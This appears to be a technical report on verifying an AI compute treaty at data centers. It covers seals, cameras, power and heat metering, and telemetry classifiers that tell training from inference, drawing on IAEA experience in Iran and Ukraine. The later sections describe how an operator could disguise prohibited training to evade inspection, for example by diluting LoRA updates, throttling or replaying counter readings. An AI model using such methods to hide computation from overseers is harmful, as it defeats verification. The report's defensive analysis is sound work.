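A seal closes a loop of wire or optical fiber through a latch, so nobody can open the latch without breaking the loop or the seal. The IAEA's traditional seal is a small metal cap with unique marks inside. Inspectors cut it off and send it to headquarters, where staff compare the marks with an earlier photograph. The IAEA is gradually replacing it with a newer passive seal that inspectors can check on the spot. Electronic seals send light through a fiber loop and record the time of any interruption. A new electronic model was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025, and the IAEA has finished designing a wireless version.

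At a data center, inspectors could seal rack doors, cable tray covers, unused network ports and the boxes that house monitoring equipment. The reference site has about 3,125 racks, at four servers per rack. Sealing the front and back of each rack would take 6,250 seals, about a quarter of the 25,800 seals and similar devices that the IAEA verified worldwide in 2024. One inspector would need 104 hours to check them on the spot at a minute each. Sending thousands of metal caps abroad for examination would be much slower, so a data center would need seals that inspectors can read in place or from a distance.

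Seals suit things that nobody has a reason to open, most clearly hardware that Article VII requires to stay off. Inspectors could disconnect a hall's power, seal the breakers and doors, and treat any broken seal as an alarm. The IAEA also uses a laser system that detects anyone entering a defined area, instead of sealing each container of nuclear material. It had installed these systems at five facilities by the end of 2024. A similar system across the entrance to a shut-down hall might replace hundreds of rack seals.

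Running racks are harder to seal, because technicians have to open them for repairs. An electronic seal would record that someone opened rack 212 at 10:04 and closed it at 10:31, and a camera would have to show what happened in between.

### Watching a data center

Scher and Thiergart use cameras only to ensure that declared chips don't leave the building. A few dozen at the doors and loading docks might be enough. Showing that nobody has changed the wiring takes many more, since the cameras have to cover both sides of every rack. If the reference site's racks stand in rows of twenty, there are nearly 160 rows and about as many aisles between them. Putting a camera at each end of each aisle would take roughly 320, and doors, docks and equipment rooms might bring the total to 400. That is almost 30% of the number of cameras the IAEA has worldwide.

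Each view is useful only if inspectors have a record to compare it with.

| View | Change to look for | Record to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Fronts and backs of racks | Someone removes a server or adds a cable | Repair log and chip register |
| Entrances to the halls | People or carts arrive at an odd hour | Door-access log |
| Loading docks | Equipment enters or leaves | Approved chip movements |
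| Places where cables enter the building | A new cable appears | Building plans |
| Power meters, network taps and other cameras | Someone opens, covers or moves a device | The inspectorate's service schedule |

The measure in the last row protects the rest of the system. A power meter is of little use if the operator can adjust it in private, so each monitoring device should be in view of a camera, and each camera should be in view of another camera.

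Chip replacement would be the most common event to check. The operator would log the planned repair with the rack number and the serial number of the faulty part. The technician would open the seal, take out the part and show its label to a fixed camera, then lock it in a sealed container. The replacement would go through the same steps in reverse. The seal's record, the footage, the log and the register should match on what moved and when.

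Reviewers would need to match these records in both directions. If the cameras film an opening that isn't in the log, it may be a hidden change to the hardware. A logged opening that doesn't appear on film suggests that the cameras missed something or that the log is false. The reference site replaces about 14 chips a day. At ten minutes per replacement, matching the records would take a reviewer a little over two hours a day, not including the records of work on cables, fans and disks.

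Onni Aarne, who works on AI hardware policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* to combine chips that can prove what software they run with tamper-evident cameras open to third parties and verifiable controls on who enters the data center. Aarne says that much of the technology exists in pieces but that nobody has standardized it. Without precise standards, governments can't require it or write it into an agreement.

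### Where cameras fall short

Good footage can establish that nobody moved or altered the chips, cables and sensors in view, but it doesn't show what the chips are computing. If fast cables already connected the 48 servers of the slow prohibited run, the cameras would show only empty aisles for a month.

Cameras become more useful when the inspectorate restricts the hardware physically. For example, if it caps the bandwidth between groups of servers by removing cables, an operator who wanted to train across those groups would have to put cables back, and a camera could record that. If the cap existed only in software settings, the operator could lift it without any visible change to the hardware.

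Cameras can miss even physical changes. A technician's body can block the view of their hands, and a camera at the end of an aisle has a poor view of the racks in the middle. No camera in the aisle can show the inside of a closed server, so a replacement server that looks right from outside may contain different parts. Inspectors would still have to open a random sample of servers.

Ordinary maintenance makes the problem worse. Spent nuclear fuel can sit in storage for years, so any movement is worth investigating, but the reference site would have about 420 chip replacements a month. The slow run occupies only a dozen racks, so an operator could hide a dozen illicit visits among hundreds of legitimate ones if reviewers checked only that each visit had a log entry.

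At one image a minute, 400 cameras produce 576,000 images a day. A reviewer who could skim ten a second would need 16 hours, or two eight-hour shifts, to view them. But moving a network cable takes seconds, so the cameras could miss it entirely. One image a second would mostly fix this but produce 34.6 million images a day, enough to occupy 120 reviewers. Software would have to do nearly all of this review. The IAEA's experience is encouraging, but its software looks for objects at nuclear facilities, and nobody has published a test on people handling cables in a busy data hall.

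The same footage could expose trade secrets, because clear pictures of racks and cables show how an operator has designed its network. Pictures of staff also help a foreign intelligence service identify people to approach. Lower resolution would protect the operator but might make a new cable impossible to see. A better compromise is to keep the images at the site, under locks that need both sides' keys, and send out only short codes computed from them. Inspectors could later use the codes to check that nobody had altered the images, provided that the operator still let them in.

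The inspectorate may also worry that the operator has modified the camera, and the operator may worry that it contains a hidden transmitter. Iran carried out "judicial and security checks" on damaged IAEA cameras before it allowed replacements in 2021, according to The Jerusalem Post. One way to reassure the operator is to deliver more cameras than the inspectorate needs and let the operator take some apart. An operator that dismantles 40 of 440 cameras at random has a 99% chance of finding a hidden transmitter if a tenth of the cameras contain one, but only a 9% chance if a single camera does. An operator worried about a single transmitter would do better to insist on wired connections and shield the cameras against radio signals.

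### The cameras in Iran

Iran's nuclear program shows what can happen to camera monitoring when a state withdraws its cooperation. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, IAEA cameras watched the workshops where Iran made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency used the footage to help track how many centrifuges Iran had. In February 2021, Iran stopped carrying out the deal's monitoring provisions. It left the cameras running but kept the recordings, and said it would hand them over if the other parties lifted their sanctions.

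That summer a sabotage attack destroyed the cameras at the Karaj workshop. In September IAEA chief Rafael Grossi said the agency's cameras in Iran would be repaired "in the coming days", as Iran International's *Agency inspectors will repair surveillance cameras in Iran in the coming days* (2021) reported. The repairs at Karaj took until December, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran will permit IAEA to replace damaged cameras at nuclear site* (2021). The IAEA also couldn't recover one destroyed camera's recordings, which remote transmission would have saved.

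In June 2022 the IAEA's board criticized Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 of the agency's cameras. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, warned that within three or four weeks it would no longer be able to reconstruct what had happened. Iran later let the agency reinstall some cameras. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* quotes a spokesman who confirmed work at several sites but did not say which ones or how many cameras were involved. The reinstalled cameras could not recover what had gone unrecorded, and the IAEA concluded that it could not restore its continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production.

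The IAEA still cannot give any information on Iran's current stock of centrifuges, according to its June 2026 report on the country, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. The agency attributes this to its lack of access to the workshops since February 2021, so the camera removal is only part of the cause. As a result, nobody outside Iran can say how many centrifuges it might have for a secret plant.

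The agency kept better track of Iran's uranium, because inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the material there. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% in June 2025, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kilograms. Then Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, the inspectors left, and the agency lost continuity of knowledge over the uranium at those sites too. It has since had to rely on satellite images, which showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

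In Ukraine, by contrast, the IAEA says cameras, electronic seals and remote data collection helped maintain continuity of knowledge at facilities that inspectors had trouble reaching. Remote monitoring can therefore replace some visits during a crisis, as long as whoever controls the site leaves the equipment alone.

Chips are more like uranium than centrifuge production in that inspectors who regain access can count what is there. If the reference site's cameras stopped recording for ten days, a recount and a new random sample could restore confidence in the register within about a week. Neither would show what the chips had computed in those ten days, when the site could have done 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 86 times the limit on training runs. Readings from the site's power meters would also be suspect, unless inspectors had other evidence that nobody had tampered with them.

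## Power and heat as a measure of how much computing took place

Every operation on a chip uses electricity, so an inspectorate that measures the electricity entering a data center can estimate an upper limit on the computing done inside. The tightness of that limit depends on where the inspectorate puts its meters and how well it can predict the energy that the declared work needs.

### Where to put the meters

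Electricity reaches a chip in stages, and an inspectorate could measure it at any of them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages at a 150-megawatt Meta site. Five buildings of about 30 megawatts each contain twelve main switchboards. The switchboards feed power panels rated at up to 197.5 kilowatts, and the panels feed the racks. Meta calculates that the same supply would support 108,000 H100s, or 1.39 kilowatts per chip, close to the 1.4 kilowatts of the reference site.

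The table divides the reference site in the same way. The last column shows what share of each meter's load would come from the slow prohibited run if its 386 chips, which together draw 540 kilowatts, were all in one place.

| Position of the meter | Load at full power | Meters needed | Slow run's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 140 MW | one per supply line | 0.39% |
| Building | 30 MW | 5 | 1.8% |
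| Main switchboard | 2.5 MW | 56 | 22% |
| Power panel | 197.5 kW | about 710 | fills nearly three panels |
| Rack | 45 kW | 3,125 | fills about twelve racks |
| Server | 11 kW | 12,500 | fills about 48 servers |

The electricity company usually owns the meter at the grid connection and bills from its readings, so it has a commercial reason to keep the meter accurate. But a state planning a violation may own the electricity company, and the operator controls every meter inside the facility. An inspectorate would therefore want its own meters. Baker and colleagues suggest installing sealed meters, monitored by cameras, on the units that distribute power to each server.

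A good billing meter is accurate to about 0.2%. At the reference site's grid connection, that means a possible error of 280 kilowatts, half of what the slow run draws. Measuring for longer averages out random noise but does not correct a meter that always reads slightly low. Inspectors could check for this by connecting a large electric heater of known power. Switching off a group of servers would be too rough a test, because a server's draw varies. Inspectors would have to repeat the heater test on later visits, because electronics drift over time.

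The sensors that come with the equipment are less accurate. Meta checked the power supplies in its racks against an oscilloscope and sensors on the power panels, and found that the power supplies consistently overstated consumption. Nvidia says its chips' own power readings are accurate to within 5 watts, but *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) cites measured errors of up to 5%, or 35 watts on a 700-watt chip. According to *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026), Nvidia's standard monitoring tool samples only about a quarter of the running time on recent chips. These readings also pass through software on the operator's machines, which is a stronger reason for an inspectorate not to rely on them.

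Even an accurate server meter measures more than the energy used for computation. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) describes a run in which a server used 210.9 kilojoules, while the one working chip used 54.5 by its own reading. Seven idle chips, the CPU and the fans used the rest.

### From energy to FLOP

The basic relationship is simple. If each operation costs r joules and the equipment uses E₀ joules on everything else, then C operations use a total energy of

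E = r × C + E₀.

An inspectorate that has measured E gets the ceiling on C by assuming the lowest plausible values of r and E₀.

The reference site uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads, for every 10^15 FLOP per second, or 1.4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP. A prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP therefore needs 1.4 × 10^12 joules, or 389 megawatt-hours.

That figure holds only for H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic efficiently. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor. It ranged from 0.79 picojoules for 8-bit arithmetic to 19.5 for 32-bit arithmetic, a factor of about 25. Most of the spread came from numerical precision. The values being multiplied also changed the energy by a factor of almost two, because they determine how many transistors switch.

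Newer chips also do more computing with the same energy. According to Meta, the GB200, a later Nvidia chip, has twice the performance per watt of the H100. If inspectors assumed that a building full of GB200s held H100s, their upper limit on how much computing took place would be half the true value.

Power measurements can overstate how much computing took place when utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves, is low. A chip that is waiting for data still draws much of its usual power. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, trained small models on six types of chip and varied the batch size, the number of examples a chip processes together. On the A100, utilization rose from 0.4% at the smallest batch size to 28.1% at the largest, while power rose only from 189 to 307 watts. High energy use is therefore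 weak evidence that much computing took place, although low energy use is good evidence that it didn't.

### How much work could hide behind the declared work

An inspectorate at a busy site mainly wants to know how much undeclared work could have run alongside the declared work without making the total look wrong. Kimpson and colleagues derive a formula for this. They assume a perfect meter and assume that the declared work really ran:

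hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + uncertainty in E₀] ÷ r_hidden.

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation might have used, and r_hidden is the least that a hidden one might use. An honest operator's work could have used r_high per operation, so the inspectorate has to accept a total that high. If the work actually used r_low per operation, the difference could have powered hidden operations.

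A declared 16-bit operation on an A100 uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and a hidden operation can add as little as 0.51. The 1.09-picojoule range could therefore hide about 2.14 operations for each declared one. Uncertainty about idle power could hide further work equal to 26% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free, so the most can be hidden when declared work takes up 42% of the chip. Hidden work could then reach 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26, or 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. It can exceed 100% because the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

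The 116% bound is pessimistic because it is calculated with every uncertain quantity at its worst value at once, which perhaps no real program could achieve. But in a test on real hardware, hidden work equal to 41% of capacity passed the energy check. The true limit for that chip is therefore between 41% and 116%, and even 41% is far too high for a treaty that relies on meters alone.

The bound falls as the inspectorate learns or assumes more.

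| What the inspectorate has | Hidden work it cannot exclude, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| A perfect meter and the verified precision of the declared work | 116% |
| Also a rerun of the declared work, at a known clock speed | 34% |
| Also grounds to assume that hidden work costs as much as a real AI model's | 7.1% |
| Also grounds to assume that the chips were never cold and idle | 5.9% |

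The second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, because a faster clock generally needs a higher voltage, which raises the energy used by each operation. Nobody has a deployable way to check the clock speed independently of the operator. Kimpson and colleagues find that without such a check, a rerun barely helps and the bound stays at about 100%.

Even 5.9% is a lot at a large site. If the same fraction applied to the reference site, it would be 5,900 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in 47 hours. The comparison is rough because the measurements come from one type of chip and its built-in energy counter, and Kimpson and colleagues do not give a version of the formula for a whole facility.

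### Heat as a second measurement

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, so measuring the heat is another way to measure the same energy. In a water-cooled building, the heat carried away each second is

heat = water flow × heat capacity of water × temperature rise.

Warming a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4,186 joules. To remove 140 megawatts of heat with a 10-degree rise in water temperature, water must flow at 140,000,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10), or about 3,300 kilograms per second. An operator would struggle to hide the pipes and pumps needed for such a large flow.

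Epoch AI uses cooling equipment to estimate the power of data centers from satellite pictures. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual rule. This match was closer than usual, as other estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of the reference value. The estimates describe how much heat the equipment can remove, which may be much more than it removes on a given day.

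Sensors inside the building would measure heat better, but heat would still be a coarser measure than electricity. A 0.1-degree error in measuring a 10-degree rise is a 1% error, or 1.4 megawatts at the reference site, before counting any error in measuring the flow. Some heat also escapes through walls and ventilation. Heat is even harder to measure at air-cooled sites. Meta's site has no central liquid cooling, and removing 140 megawatts with air warmed by 10 degrees would take about 11,600 cubic meters of air per second, spread over many vents.

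Heat measurements also respond more slowly than power measurements. A power meter registers a change within a second, but if the cooling system held 1,000 tonnes of water, the water would take five minutes to circulate once, and the metal and concrete around it would take longer to warm up or cool down. An inspectorate should therefore compare total heat with total electricity use over a day or more, after allowing for pumps and fans whose heat never enters the water.

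If the heat exceeds the metered electricity, either a sensor is wrong or power is entering through an unmetered route, such as a hidden cable or a generator. If the electricity exceeds the heat, some of it may be going to another building, or a second cooling system may be carrying heat away. Agreement between the two suggests that the meters are accurate, but it doesn't narrow the range of possible FLOP, because a joule of heat, like a joule of electricity, can correspond to very different amounts of computing. A hidden room with its own power and cooling would leave the two totals in agreement, so inspectors would have to find it on foot.

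### Balancing the site's energy

The inspectorate looks for undeclared work by comparing the metered energy with what the declared workloads should have used. It multiplies the number of operations in each workload by the expected energy per operation, adds allowances for idle chips, networking, storage and cooling, and treats any metered energy above that total as unexplained.

Suppose 1% remains at the reference site. That is 1.4 megawatts, enough to run 1,000 chips. Together they do 10^18 FLOP per second, so they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 11.6 days. Chips that do twice as much per watt would take 5.8 days. A100s would take about 21 days, assuming the 2.53 picojoules per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured on part of a real language model.

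Getting the unexplained share down to 1% would be hard. When Enskat and Wiesner predicted power from utilization with one formula per type of chip, their predictions were off by about 10% on average. An error of that size at the reference site could hide the use of 10,000 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. The average error fell to about 1% when they used a separate formula for each precision and batch size, so detailed declarations help a lot. However, they tested the formulas on the same data they had used to make them, with single chips and no attempt at deception. Errors that vary randomly between servers would mostly cancel across 12,500 servers, but an error that affects every server in the same way, such as one from a software update, would not.

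Cooling is one source of shared error. In Meta's planning figures, cooling and other mechanical systems take about a tenth of each switchboard's power, and on hot summer days they sometimes exceeded the plan for short periods. The inspectorate should meter them separately so that it doesn't mistake extra cooling during a heat wave for a thousand extra chips. Honest operators also use power for calculations whose results they discard. Meta's software can make each GB200 draw up to nearly 800 watts this way, to smooth out swings in demand that might otherwise endanger the grid. An operator would have to declare this work, and the inspectorate would have to allow for energy used without producing a result it could check.

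Baker and colleagues also describe a method that avoids converting energy into FLOP. The inspectorate uses the meters only to count chip-hours, the hours in which each chip was active. It then divides the declared operations by the number an efficient chip would do in an hour, and subtracts the result from the metered total to find how many chip-hours are left over. The reference site has 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 278,000.

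Many honest operators use their chips inefficiently. A chip serving a chatbot at 10% of its peak 16-bit speed does about 10^14 FLOP per second, a tenth of the reference site's rate. An inspectorate that assumed the reference site's rate would be unable to account for nine-tenths of an honest site's chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the rate that similar workloads achieve in practice, and helping operators to reach it. That would reduce false alarms, but an operator whose programs ran faster than the inspectorate assumed would have chip-hours left over for undeclared work.

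Metering alone can therefore rule out a violation that needs more energy than the site received. A building whose power lines carry at most 50 kilowatts would take at least 324 days to do 10^24 FLOP on H100s at the reference site's efficiency, or about half that on GB200s. But metering can't rule out a violation that replaces declared work. If the operator declares that 386 chips spent the month answering questions, but they spent it training a model at the same power draw, the energy total will match the declaration. The pattern of power use over time might still reveal the training, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) argue from simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

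### Chips that should be off

The shutdown rule in Article VII is the easiest to check with meters, because a compliant site should draw almost no power and the energy used per operation hardly matters. Sixteen H100s, the most that the treaty allows outside declared sites, draw about 22 kilowatts. That is 0.016% of the reference site's load and far below what a meter at the grid connection could detect. In a shut-down hall with a few kilowatts of lighting, it would be the largest load. Even idle chips would be noticeable, since the A100 that Kimpson and colleagues tested drew between 63 and 96 watts when it was running no work.

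The meters have to cover every source of power, including batteries and generators. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that a drop in workload and a switch to backup supply can look identical at the grid connection. An operator could appear to have shut down a hall that was still running on diesel. Baker and colleagues recommend inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Measuring heat also helps, because a server gets warm whatever its power source. A thermal camera could pick out one working rack among hundreds of cold ones.

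A meter built for several megawatts may be inaccurate at a few kilowatts, so inspectors should fit a smaller one or disconnect the supply. If they disconnect the supply and seal the breakers, they can conclude from any reading above zero, without statistical analysis, that someone has reconnected something.

### Sites with a mixture of chips

The hardest site to meter is one with old AI chips, new ones and computers that do no AI work. Suppose half the reference site's power went to H100s and half to GB200s. At Meta's ratio, the GB200 half would do twice as much computing as the H100 half. If 1.4 megawatts were unexplained, the inspectorate couldn't tell whether it powered 1,000 H100-equivalents or 2,000, and would have to assume 2,000.

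Other kinds of computing widen the range further. A weather simulation may use 32-bit arithmetic, which on the A100 took up to 25 times as much energy per operation as the most energy-efficient 8-bit arithmetic. The inspectorate could accept such a simulation as the explanation for energy use only if it could confirm by other means that the simulation ran. Baker and colleagues suggest moving this work to chips that aren't specialized for AI, developing separate checks for each type of program, or showing inspectors the work when it isn't sensitive.

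The practical remedy is to put each type of chip on its own switchboard with its own meter. This costs little in a new building but could mean moving racks in an existing one. Meta's engineers considered it impractical to move their AI racks once installed, because they would have to lay the fiber again. Article V only requests separation from non-AI computers, so some inspectorates would inherit sites where several types of AI chip share a meter, and would have to tolerate a larger unexplained share there.

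### What governments already ask for

Current disclosure rules serve energy planning and export control, and their figures are much too coarse for this kind of accounting. A 2024 European Union regulation requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use once a year. The reference site would report about 1.2 million megawatt-hours, and the slow prohibited run would account for 0.03% of that.

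Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in a speech on November 12, 2026 that a new law would require data centers to submit both their electricity use and their chip numbers, according to Malaysiakini's Chinese-language report *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026). He added that 55 of 117 approved data center projects were operating. The digital ministry expects to bring a data center bill to Parliament in 2027, subject to government approval, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

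Malaysia already collects some power data. Supply agreements require data centers to declare their demand for each year (w.media, *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers*). The government also publishes a national total, which was 1,102 megawatts in April 2026 (Choy, 2026, *Malaysia’s data centres using only half of approved power, water capacity*). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) describes a rating tool, planned for all registered projects from February 2026, that covers the ratio of a building's total energy use to that of its computing equipment. An inspectorate would need that ratio to estimate overheads.

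The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports an objection from Tom's Hardware that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips at a site from its power use alone. For example, Malaysia's total of 1,102 megawatts could run about 790,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, but much of it may go to ordinary servers with no AI chips. Requiring operators to report chip numbers as well would help, though the minister has since said that they will have to declare only the chips that US export controls cover. Any other AI chips would add to a site's power use without appearing in its chip count.

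## Telling training from inference by telemetry

Energy totals can't distinguish training from inference when both draw the same power, but moment-to-moment changes in power use sometimes can. Telemetry means continuous measurements of equipment, such as power draw or temperature, and workload classification means using telemetry to work out what kind of computation is running. Several groups tested workload classification in 2026. It works very well on ordinary workloads but less reliably when someone disguises the training, and nearly all the evidence comes from single chips or single servers.

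### Why the two jobs load a chip differently

A training step has three phases. The forward pass runs the model on a batch of data, and the backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations, computes the corrections to the weights. Both passes keep the arithmetic units busy. The chip then applies the corrections in the optimizer update. This takes little arithmetic, but the chip has to read and rewrite every weight it is training, so it spends most of the update waiting for memory and its power draw drops. When many chips train together, they also pause to combine their corrections. The cycle repeats with each batch, often about once a second.

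Inference consists only of forward passes, which come in two forms. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and must fetch the weights from memory again for each one, so the arithmetic units are often idle. A busy server handles many requests that start and finish at different times, so its power draw lacks the steady cycle seen in training.

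Inspectors can check sensor readings for the dip during each training update or for the regular rhythm of the steps. The prefill phase of inference is harder to distinguish from training because it loads the chip much like the first phase of a training step.

### From a trace to a label

To build a classifier, researchers record telemetry from many programs whose type they know. Software cuts each recording, or trace, into windows of a few seconds and reduces each window to a list of numbers called features. One feature might be the share of the signal between two frequencies, and another how strongly the signal repeats.

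The experiments below mostly use a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and ends in a label. An algorithm picks the tests that best separate the known examples. The classifier labels a new window as training if enough of the trees give it that label. Lowering that threshold catches more training but raises more false alarms.

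A classifier's accuracy means little unless it is tested on recordings that differ from those used to build it. Researchers therefore hold out, for example, all recordings of one model, one type of chip or one method of disguising the workload. Holding out a disguise comes closest to what an inspectorate would face, since a cheating operator would not supply examples of its method in advance.

The measurements can come from sensors that the inspectorate attaches or from counters that the operator's chips report. Counters are very easy to read and cover more quantities, but their readings reach the inspectorate through the operator's software. An attached sensor measures physical activity on a cable directly.

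### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested an attached sensor on a single H200, the H100's successor. They clamped a current probe around the chip's power cable and sampled it ten million times a second. Their 930 five-second traces cover 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting and idling. They recorded each model ten times doing inference and ten times in each of three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights; low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes only a small set of added weights; and training in which the chip processes several batches before each update.

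The classifier first separates AI work from everything else, then training from inference. None of its 30 features depends on the absolute size of the current, so it can't identify training simply by its higher power draw.

On models that were not in the fitting data, the classifier was right 97% of the time. For comparison, 510 of the 930 traces are training, so a classifier that always answered "training" would be right 55% of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore also report a macro F1 score, which gives the three classes equal weight. For each class,

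F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of traces with a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of traces deserving the label that get it. The macro F1 is the average over the classes. Always answering "training" would score about 0.24, and the classifier scored 0.955.

Such fast sampling was unnecessary. Almost all of the signal lies below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still 95% at 1/256 of the original sampling rate.

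To test whether an operator could evade the classifier, Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded another 680 traces of training disguised as inference in four ways. The table gives 95% intervals for the share of these traces that the classifier detected.

| Disguise | Classifier that has seen no disguises | Classifier that has seen the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in small pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% |
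| Full fine-tuning diluted with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| LoRA diluted with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

Diluted LoRA is hard to catch because it changes so few weights. Its update takes up only about 1% of the five-second trace and barely affects features calculated over the whole window. The added rule looks for a single brief dip of the right kind. It raises detection to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed it with this disguise in mind, so that figure probably overstates how well the classifier would detect a new disguise. The rule also caused some false alarms on traces they had not used to set it.

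The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. To still finish in a month, the slow prohibited run at the reference site would need about 540 to 1,260 chips instead of 386. That is at most 1.3% of the site's chips, which a determined operator might well accept.

The inference traces in this experiment contain only prefill. This makes the comparison demanding but leaves out decode, which is much of what a chatbot's chips do. Every training trace contains at least one complete update, but a run with longer steps could leave some five-second windows with no update.

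### Counters that the chips report

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used Nvidia's standard management software to read nine of the chips' own counters once a second. These included power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and traffic to the rest of the server. Reading them doesn't measurably slow the chip or reveal any weights or data. (Rahman works at MIRI.)

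They ran 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 non-AI ones (16 by another count in the paper). The 1,404 runs used nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop model to the B200. The classifier calculates 166 features for each window. Most are simple statistics such as the average and spread of each counter. Others measure how regularly power, utilization and memory use repeat, or how quickly memory fills up at the start of a run.

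The patterns over time are essential. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 non-training configurations had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training, so a rule based on that ratio alone would have flagged more than a third of them as training.

With 30-second windows, the classifier was 98.2% accurate. It identified 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of non-training windows. At that error rate, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips at a time at the reference site, eight times as many as the slow run uses.

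In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then improved the classifier. It learned to catch every disguise it had seen. When they held out one of the 20 families of disguise at a time, it caught 92.2% of the held-out disguises on average, but less than 90% for five of the families. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, and some of the resulting disguises escaped it up to 94% of the time. Once improved with other disguises from that round, the classifier caught 87% of the held-out disguises based on full fine-tuning but only 43% of those based on LoRA. Diluted LoRA was thus the hardest case for both kinds of measurement.

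Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics favors the defender. Training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as inference on them, so an evader can only move the energy around or train less. But this helps an inspectorate only if it knows how many tokens the chip processed, and it would have to get that number from the operator's declarations. Rahman and Tajdari also conclude that the overhead of disguising training makes it unviable at the scale of the largest models. The treaty's limit is far below that scale, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether a run of 10^24 FLOP could be disguised.

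All these results assume that the counter readings are genuine. As Gargiulo and Kulp point out, an operator could replay readings from an authorized workload while running a different one, and no improvement to the classifier would help. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a real system would need:

- a way to read the counters that the operator's software can't alter
- signatures from a key in the hardware, with safeguards against replayed readings
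- proof that the monitoring program is the approved version

These are on-chip mechanisms, and robust versions may be years away. Until then, counters are better suited to a cloud company checking its customers than to an inspectorate checking a state, because the customers don't control the software underneath their own.

A cheap external power meter can expose some disguises that the AI chip's own counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer connected to a plug-in meter. On ordinary workloads, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the AI chip reported. Several disguises kept the main processor, which the chip's counters don't cover, so busy that the gap grew to between 180 and 230 watts.

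### Probing a chip that nobody trusts

An inspectorate could also give the chip a problem and time the answer, which should take longer if the chip is busy with other work. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assuming that the inspectorate trusts neither the chip nor its server.

Three of the four probes are computing problems, each of which strains a different part of the chip. One is a search the chip can split among thousands of parallel threads, another is a calculation it must do in sequence, and the third is a set of large matrix multiplications. The probes ran alongside language models on an H100 and on a T4, an older and smaller Nvidia chip. The models delayed the probes' answers, and larger models generally delayed them more.

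In their fourth probe, the inspectorate fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data, then at unpredictable times asks for a calculation that needs all of it. When the data was in the server's ordinary memory instead, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. A model with 72 billion weights was too large to fit beside the data, so the delay was clearly visible.

The computing problems have to run continuously, which uses extra power and slows legitimate work. The memory probe uses little power and barely slows the chip, but it occupies three-quarters of the 80 gigabytes of memory on a standard H100.

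None of the four probes distinguishes training from inference, and Monfared and colleagues do not give error rates. The probes might be most useful on chips that an operator declares idle but wants to keep switched on as spares. These chips have no legitimate work for the probes to slow down, and random data in their memory would leave little room for a model.

### Comparing a chip with its own declared work

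Inspectors could also check whether a chip is doing what its operator declared, rather than whether it is training. They would record the chip running each declared workload and later flag anything that looked different. They would need no examples of prohibited work, and a cheater would have to imitate particular workloads rather than just avoid looking like training.

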